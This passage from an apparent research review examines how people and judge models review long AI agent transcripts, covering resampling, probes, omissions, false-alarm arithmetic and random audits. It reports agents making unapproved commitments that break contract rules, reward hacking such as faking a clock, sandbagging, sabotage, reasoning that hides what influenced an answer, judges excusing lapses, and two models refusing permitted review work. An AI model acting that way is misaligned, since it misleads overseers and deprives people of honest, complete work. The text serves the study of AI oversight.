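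A much simpler filter, which lists only the actions that changed something outside the agent, would cut the 98 actions here to two, both worth reading. The reviewer would need a record of what each action changed, which a log of browser clicks may not provide.

Collections of failed runs give little idea of how common this kind of harm is. In 92 of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents did nothing to any shared or outside system. Simulated workplaces are more informative. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work among simulated colleagues and graded both what they did and whether they left alone what they should have.

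In one task, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 played the programming director of a television station and had to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaced a local show. In two of three runs, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required that agreement in writing. In one of those runs, the agent passed the other 11 of the task's 12 checks. It told the advertiser that no replacement date was confirmed, but only after it had sent the offer.

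*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state but breaks a mandatory rule. The strongest agents in *CoworkerBench* often failed in a similar way. On tasks that tested both technical work and conduct towards other people, 79% of their failed runs passed every technical check. A reviewer who measured only how each step influenced the technical result would have found no failure to explain in those runs.

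A researcher could instead measure influence on the harm itself, as in the blackmail experiment. A step that made an unapproved offer more likely would then score high even if the schedule came out perfectly. But the researcher has to define the harm first, and once it is defined, having a judge model search the transcript for it takes far less compute than measuring influence.

The definition seems to matter more than how much the judge reads. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs three times each, without the list of checks, and decide whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. When these judges approved a run despite a failed check, they left the lapse out of their explanation in 47% of cases, described the act and called it right in 39%, and named it as a problem but excused it in 14%. The models approved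 the two runs with the unapproved offer in all 30 readings, and endorsed the offer itself in 19. By contrast, a judge model that had the checks agreed with the shared verdict of two human reviewers on 97.8% of individual rulings.

### Decisions that come before the reasoning

If the outcome is nearly certain before the model writes its first sentence, the reasoning has no pivotal step. Resampling correctly gives every sentence a low score, but the reviewer learns nothing about why the model acted as it did. A reviewer who instead picks out sentences that look like decisions may do worse and mistake them for the cause.

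Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether four fairly small reasoning models decide early whether to comply with harmful and harmless requests. They trained a probe on each model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. The token's text was almost no help in predicting the outcome.

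They also cut the reasoning short at several points and had the model respond eight times from each. After only 20% of the reasoning, the eight responses rarely disagreed about whether to refuse. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so an even split scores 1. The average was below 0.2, about what a 95/5 split would give.

The text often gave a different impression. In 15% to 34% of the traces, the model switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. But 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the response, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of responses already went the same way. Backtracking was among the most influential kinds of sentence in the mathematics experiments, but a reviewer who looked for it here would mostly find changes of mind with no detectable effect on the response.

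Like the forced-answer test in mathematics, this test doesn't count the effect of the later reasoning a sentence would have led to, so it probably understates how much the reasoning matters. Turning reasoning on also changed the usual response to as many as 30% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the choice of whether to call a tool, which is closer to an agent's work. In two small models, a probe predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before any reasoning began. The researchers then calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't, and added or subtracted that difference as the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of the choices. Adding a pattern from an unrelated decision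 reversed none.

When the intervention changed a model's choice, the reasoning often changed to support it. One model, asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under the intervention, it justified setting the volume to 100 instead. A reader would find a sentence in which the model seems to decide this, but the intervention caused the choice and doesn't appear in the text.

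This doesn't prove that the reasoning was for show. The researchers kept pushing the model while it reasoned, so the push could have acted through the reasoning as well as before it. The early prediction also matched the one at the end of the reasoning only a little more than 80% of the time, so the model may sometimes have changed its mind while reasoning.

The visible reasoning also seems to matter more on hard problems. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to track two much larger models. On general-knowledge questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's answer with at least 90% confidence from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces. On graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved at about the same rate as a judge model that read only the text.

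They also found that reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realisations were about twice as frequent per step in traces where the probe was less confident. But these moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. Which came first depended on the model, the questions and how the researchers defined a change. Backtracking may therefore help a reviewer choose which traces to read, but it is a poor guide to which sentence in a trace was pivotal.

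Training can also change when a model forms its decision. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model trained to reason about whether to intervene in a conversation formed its decision during the reasoning, while a version that answered directly had already formed it at the start.

Even if an agent makes a decision before it starts reasoning in a turn, something in an earlier turn may have caused that decision. For example, if the choice at turn 12 is settled as that turn begins, the cause may be a web page the agent read at turn 9. A researcher can test this by changing the page and running the agent again, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did with search results. Researchers could also use probes to find when a choice became predictable, but this requires access to the model's internals.

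### Causes the model never mentions

Even a full chain of thought may not include what influenced the model's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Both the reasoning and the final answer acknowledged the hint in 32.4% of these cases, only the reasoning in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%.

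The share without any acknowledgement was 2.4% when the hint was a professor's opinion and about 38% when it was a visual pattern in the prompt, although the second figure comes from only 186 cases. Even when the model gives reasons in its answer, they may not have appeared in its reasoning. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning leaned towards a different option from the hinted one, but its answer defended the hinted option with a new biological argument.

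The 11.8% is a rough figure. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "leaked", so an acknowledgement of the hint that used none of the keywords would be counted as no acknowledgement. Other keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", can appear in ordinary reasoning and be counted as acknowledgement. The figure also includes any cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint.

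In most of these cases, a search of the reasoning would have found the hint. A review of pivotal steps could still skip the sentence that mentions it, because removing that sentence leaves its source in the prompt, as with the talk of survival in the blackmail experiment. When the reasoning doesn't mention an influence, a reviewer who suspects it can run the agent again without it. A reviewer who doesn't suspect anything in particular has no obvious place to start, because a long run contains thousands of possible influences.

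### Steps that never happened

A step that the agent left out has no turn number, so resampling can't replace it or score it directly. In the sales report run, comparing a few rows with the old program's output would have exposed the wrong order, but the agent never did this.

Such omissions are common in failed runs. When Wang and colleagues had Claude label the symptoms of their 95 failures, it found missing or incomplete verification in 44. The agents also frequently failed to act on contrary evidence, which is another kind of omission. *TheAgentCompany* describes another run in which a colleague told the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next. The agent never did, and considered the task finished. A reader who saw only the agent's question and the colleague's helpful reply would find nothing wrong.

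Resampling can sometimes reveal an omission indirectly. Suppose a reviewer resamples from the turn before the agent delivers its report. Half the rollouts first compare the rows with the old output, and 80% of those succeed. Of the rollouts that deliver the report at once, only 10% succeed. The decision to deliver would then score as pivotal, and the reviewer could find the missing comparison in the other rollouts. But if the model almost never makes the comparison, almost no rollout will contain it, so resampling works worst for checks that the model habitually skips.

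Judge models have a similar weakness, in that they detect missing facts less reliably than added or altered ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on medical notes that AI systems draft from consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and had judge models compare each note with the conversation. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, compared with 50% for guessing.

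Other tests had similar results. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggled to identify passages deleted from poems, number sequences and code changes. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), three older Qwen models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. They caught 71% to 86% of wrong entries, but the two smaller models noticed only 10% and 15% of missing answers. The largest noticed 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of more than five unsupported additions to lists that had nothing missing.

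Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves the judge no text to examine. Rewording the question or taking several votes mostly changed how often judges raised an alarm, without making the alarms much more accurate. Listing the facts that the conversation established and then looking for each one in the note did help, but two versions of this method still missed most omissions. One caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. The other caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Human readers may be better at catching omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

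A list should be easier to make for an agent, because the task and the organisation's rules often specify which actions the agent must take. A program can then look for each action in the log. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether agents follow their instructions. Among customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores, the tool found 11 cases where the agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of using the required calculator. But in 449 of the 723 instances it found, the agent had only broken a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A reviewer would need to rank the rules by importance before reading the results.

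### What would catch each kind of miss

The table also covers altered records, which METR's investigators found in the Hugging Face case. The last column assumes an attentive reader with enough time.

| What the review misses | What could catch it | Would reading the whole transcript catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence spread over many steps | Rollouts from points far apart, or a comparison of many similar runs | Sometimes, but each step may look reasonable |
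| A harmful action that changes nothing afterwards | A list of changes outside the agent, checked against written rules | Yes, if the reader knows the rule |
| A decision settled before the reasoning | Reruns with a different prompt or tool result, or probes | Rarely, because the stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| A cause the model never mentions | Reruns without the suspected cause | Rarely, though the reader may notice the cause in the prompt |
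| A check the agent never made | A list of required actions, compared with the log | Only if the reader thinks of the missing check |
| A record the agent altered | A separate log that the agent can't edit | Only if the alteration left traces |

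## How good is full review, and how should a reading budget be split?

In practice, full review means a judge model or a person working under time pressure, and both make mistakes. It is fairer to compare a review of pivotal steps with these reviewers than with an attentive reader who has enough time and would catch much of what such a review misses.

### What judge models catch when they read everything

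METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, to find out how well its judge models worked. People checked 2,690 of the transcripts.

The collection concentrates on two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or breaking its rules instead of doing the work. One agent, told to make a training program run faster, skipped the training and handed in the original model. Sandbagging means deliberately performing worse than the agent could. METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking but no severe natural sandbagging, so it produced most of the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sandbag and having another model edit the instruction out of the reasoning.

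The judges read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk for context, and gave suspicion scores from 0 to 10. METR was interested in the cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, because its staff could check about that many during an evaluation. At that cut-off, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. A year of model progress therefore did little to improve sandbagging detection. One possible reason is that the transcript doesn't contain the evidence, since an agent imitating a weaker model may look just like one. Two other new models,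 Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, although Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have changed this.

The results may overstate how well the judges perform. METR found its examples of reward hacking through odd scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the test leaves out any case that all three methods missed. METR also expects about 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumed harmless, or roughly 490, to have the wrong label. The instructed sandbagging was often obvious. On the other hand, METR made little effort to improve its prompt, and Hall and Thompson kept it nearly unchanged.

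Judges can also miss blatant cases. One agent, asked to speed up a program, changed the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations". Newer judges are much better, but seeing the full transcript doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice what is in it.

### How many of the alarms are real?

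A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but when misbehaviour is rare, most alarms will be false. If b is the share of runs that are bad, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose 1 run in 100 is bad, and a judge has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 runs, the judge catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14%, are real. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of misbehaviour.

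| Share of runs that are bad | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The 2% row is close to the rate Zhang found in real coding sessions for each of two severe behaviours. If 1 run in 100 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, with no loss of recall, for half of the alarms to be real.

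This is still an effective way to choose runs. A team that reads the 575 flagged runs finds 80 bad ones, whereas 575 runs chosen at random would contain about six. But the team misses the other 20 bad runs, and it has to read all 575 flagged ones. Some of those could be millions of tokens long, so the team will probably need triage within runs as well.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested aren't good enough where someone has to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate works by correcting the share of runs that the judge flags:

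b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of the runs, so b is 0.0075/0.75, or 1%. However, this estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate very accurately. If the true rate were 4% instead of 5%, b would be 2.3%. The correction is much more reliable for common behaviour. If the judge flags 20% of runs, the estimate is 20% when the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 21% when it is 4%. For rare behaviour, people would have to check a sample of the alarms before trusting the estimate.

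### One step at a time or the whole transcript?

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared stepwise and whole-transcript judging on 237 solutions to very hard physics questions. Three recent models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and eight judge models looked for the first false step in each.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The first share alone, known as recall, would reward a judge for flagging everything. One of the eight judges flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but passed only 8% of the sound ones.

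Judges that read the whole solution had an average balanced accuracy of 0.637 and named the right step in 26% of the flawed solutions. In the stepwise version, they saw the solution only up to the current step, and a flag at any step counted against the whole solution. Their average balanced accuracy was then 0.614, and they named the right step in 20% of the flawed solutions.

The difference in balanced accuracy is small, and its cause is unclear. The stepwise judges couldn't see how an argument continued, and they made many decisions, each of which could produce a false alarm. The choice of judge made a much larger difference. Among judges that read the whole solution, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.84, and the best, Fable 5, still missed 27% of the flawed solutions.

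As in failure attribution, false alarms add up over a long run. If a judge wrongly flags each clean step with probability f, independently, then the chance that it flags a clean run of n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 100 clean steps would flag over 99% of clean 500-step runs. To flag only 5% of those runs, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 steps. Fable 5 passed 96.7% of the sound physics solutions in the stepwise test. If those solutions had about ten steps each, it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of steps, and at that rate it would flag roughly 81% of clean 500-step runs.

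In real runs, false alarms probably cluster, because a judge that gets one step wrong is likely to get similar steps wrong. This would lower the share of clean runs flagged, but a reviewer still shouldn't treat one flagged step as a verdict on a long run. Ranking the flagged steps and reading the highest-ranked ones in context makes more sense. Having the judge examine fewer steps also helps. With a 1% error rate per step and independent errors, it would flag 39% of clean runs if it examined only 50 steps of each.

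### What a reviewer already believes about the outcome

When Yeadon and colleagues also gave the judges the correct final answer, the judges' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Almost all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where a judge could see that something had gone wrong without checking the reasoning. In the 24 solutions with a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, the judges caught no more errors than before.

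In a further test, when seven judges were told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, they accepted 55% of the solutions in which they had previously identified the exact false step. When given the true answer, they accepted only 1%. Hearing that all the tests had passed might similarly reassure a judge reviewing an agent's work, though this experiment covered only physics.

Human experts don't agree completely either, even when they read everything. In a pilot, six annotators each checked the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. One expert's full review is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a triage method, especially if the method has to pick the same step.

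### Longer transcripts affect judges differently

The physics solutions typically had about a dozen steps, so they are weak evidence of how judges cope with long transcripts. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested this directly with artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. In each session, an assistant looked up a personal detail for a customer, and the judge had to decide whether the detail had leaked from another customer's records. The judge also received a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the two.

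Two of the seven judge models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points of balanced accuracy as sessions got longer. They were almost perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. The other five stayed about the same or improved by up to 9 points. The average across the seven declined smoothly, which didn't match any of the models. Nothing in the short-session results predicted which two would fail, so a team can only find out by testing its own judge at the lengths it will use.

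These are older models, and 64 turns is short for a current agent. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, perhaps because they reveal more. That result concerns only the reasoning text, and a long run may also contain thousands of lines of routine tool output.

Some problems are invisible in a single transcript of any length. Xu expresses the limit as

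best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different clean and leaking transcripts are. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. If the assistant gives one customer's address to another, and any address would look equally plausible, TV is 0 and even a perfect reader can only guess. Without the second run, the judges duly scored about 50% at every length.

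The judges often missed the leak even when it was visible. In the easiest version, the assistant might give a blood type as the delivery address. A short program could detect every such leak, but nine judges averaged only 61%. For seven of them, adding one sentence that told the judge to check whether the value was the right kind of information raised the average from 59% to 84%, with no change in the material they reviewed.

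Other failures are visible only when a reviewer compares several runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, includes misuse campaigns and covert sabotage among its examples, and finds that judges reading one transcript at a time miss such failures. Reading every transcript in full, but separately, therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

### Do selected steps work as well as the whole transcript?

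The ideal test would give one group of reviewers the whole transcripts of runs with known problems, and another group only the pivotal steps from the same runs. No published study appears to have done this with steps chosen by their measured influence, for either human reviewers or judge models. The closest comparisons use steps chosen in other ways.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps. People labelled each run as a success or a failure, and judge models then predicted the labels from different selections of screenshots. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini.

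| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The last screenshot | 83.8% |
| Up to 12 evenly spaced screenshots | 90.3% |
| Up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots | 90.8% |
| Every screenshot | 90.6% |
| Screenshots selected for their relevance | 87.6% |

Evenly spaced screenshots worked as well as the full set, and better than a method that tried to find the relevant ones. That method also used about 20 times as many tokens as the judge with 48 screenshots. The methods used different prompts as well as different screenshots, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. A sample of 48 includes every screenshot from a run with 48 or fewer, so the result for 12 is more informative.

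The same experiment supports reading a few steps carefully over skimming many. With the same total number of pixels, 12 fairly sharp screenshots gave 90.3% accuracy and 192 very small ones gave 86.7%.

However, it is much easier to judge from a sample whether a phone task succeeded than to find misconduct. The end of the run usually shows whether the task is done, and the last screenshot alone gave 84% accuracy. Misconduct may be visible in only one step, which an evenly spaced sample can easily skip.

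*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a more extreme selection, in which the judge saw only the agent's final reply. In 200 pairs of runs, one run had a fault in its steps but both runs ended with the same reply, so a judge that saw only the reply couldn't tell them apart. A judge that saw all the steps, with instructions to check each one, told every pair apart. For faults that did change the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference. A reviewer can therefore skip most of the steps when the fault shows in the final reply, but not when the reply looks normal.

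Judge models have sometimes detected sabotage better from selected excerpts than from the whole transcript, apparently because the agent's explanations made its sabotage look like part of the task. So full review isn't always the most accurate method. But those excerpts were chosen because they looked suspicious, not because they changed the rest of the run, and the judge that chose them had to read the whole transcript first.

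### Dividing 50 steps between chosen and random ones

A reviewer can't know how much a selection of steps leaves out without testing it, and one way to test it is to read a random sample of the other steps. For example, if a run has 500 steps and the reviewer has time for 50, they could read 25 that seem important and 25 drawn at random from the remaining 475.

If 5 bad steps lie among those 475, the chance that the random draw includes at least one is

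1 − (450/475 × 449/474 × 448/473 × 447/472 × 446/471) ≈ 24%.

If there is only one bad step, such as a single attempt to use a colleague's password, the chance of reading it is about 5%. To have a 90% chance of reading at least one of five bad steps, the reviewer would have to read 175 random steps. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad step on sight.

A clean random sample is also weak evidence that the rest of the run is clean. If a share p of the unchosen steps is bad, the chance that 25 random steps are all clean is roughly (1 − p)²⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 11%. A reviewer who finds no bad steps can therefore say with 95% confidence only that at most about 11% of the unchosen steps are bad, which could still mean about 50 bad steps in this run.

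Reading random steps is a poor way to find problems in a single run. If the ranking of steps is better than chance, the next 25 steps on the list should contain more bad ones than 25 random steps would. Random steps are still worth reading because reading them tests the ranking, and the results accumulate over many runs.

For example, suppose a team reviews 20 runs in this way and reads 500 chosen and 500 random steps. It finds 30 bad steps among the chosen ones and 2 among the random ones. The random steps are 500 of the 9,500 that the ranking left out, so the estimated number of bad steps it missed is

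2 × 9,500/500 = 38.

The ranking's recall is then 30/(30 + 38), or about 44%. The two bad steps in the random sample imply that the ranking missed more bad steps (38) than it found (30). This estimate is rough because it relies on only two bad steps, and the true recall could be anywhere from about 18% to 87%. If all 500 random steps had been clean, the team could say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of the unchosen steps were bad, or 57 of the 9,500.

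If random steps keep revealing problems, the team should improve the ranking or read more widely. If they reveal none over many runs, the team can move some of the time spent on random steps to chosen ones, but it shouldn't stop random sampling, because agents change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A selection method that worked on earlier agents may therefore work less well on newer ones.

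Isolated steps are hard to understand, so a reviewer might prefer to draw five blocks of five consecutive steps. This provides context but samples fewer places in the run. If the five bad steps are next to one another, 25 separate steps have a 24% chance of including at least one, while five blocks have about a 9% chance. A reasonable compromise is to draw separate steps and read the neighbours only when a step is unclear.

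A judge model can also read everything and leave the final decision to a person. When Anthropic tested its audits on three saboteur models, the automated audit identified only one on its own. A person found evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts the judge had scored highest. The judge's ranking helped even when the automated audit missed a saboteur, which is a reason to spend human time on the highest-scored transcripts as well as on a random sample.

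Random reading may also deter misconduct. If reviewers always read the steps that look like plans or changes of direction, an agent could learn to misbehave elsewhere. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to work out when occasional random audits deter misconduct. In their model, audits work only if evidence of the misconduct survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalty in its training objective is large enough. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, no frequency of audits will deter every type of agent. The model also predicts that agents that misbehave despite stronger auditing will put more effort into hiding it.

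Reviewers can meet the conditions about evidence and timing fairly easily by drawing the random steps after the run has ended, from a log that the agent can't edit. The developer sets the penalty, and an agent may not respond to it as the model assumes.
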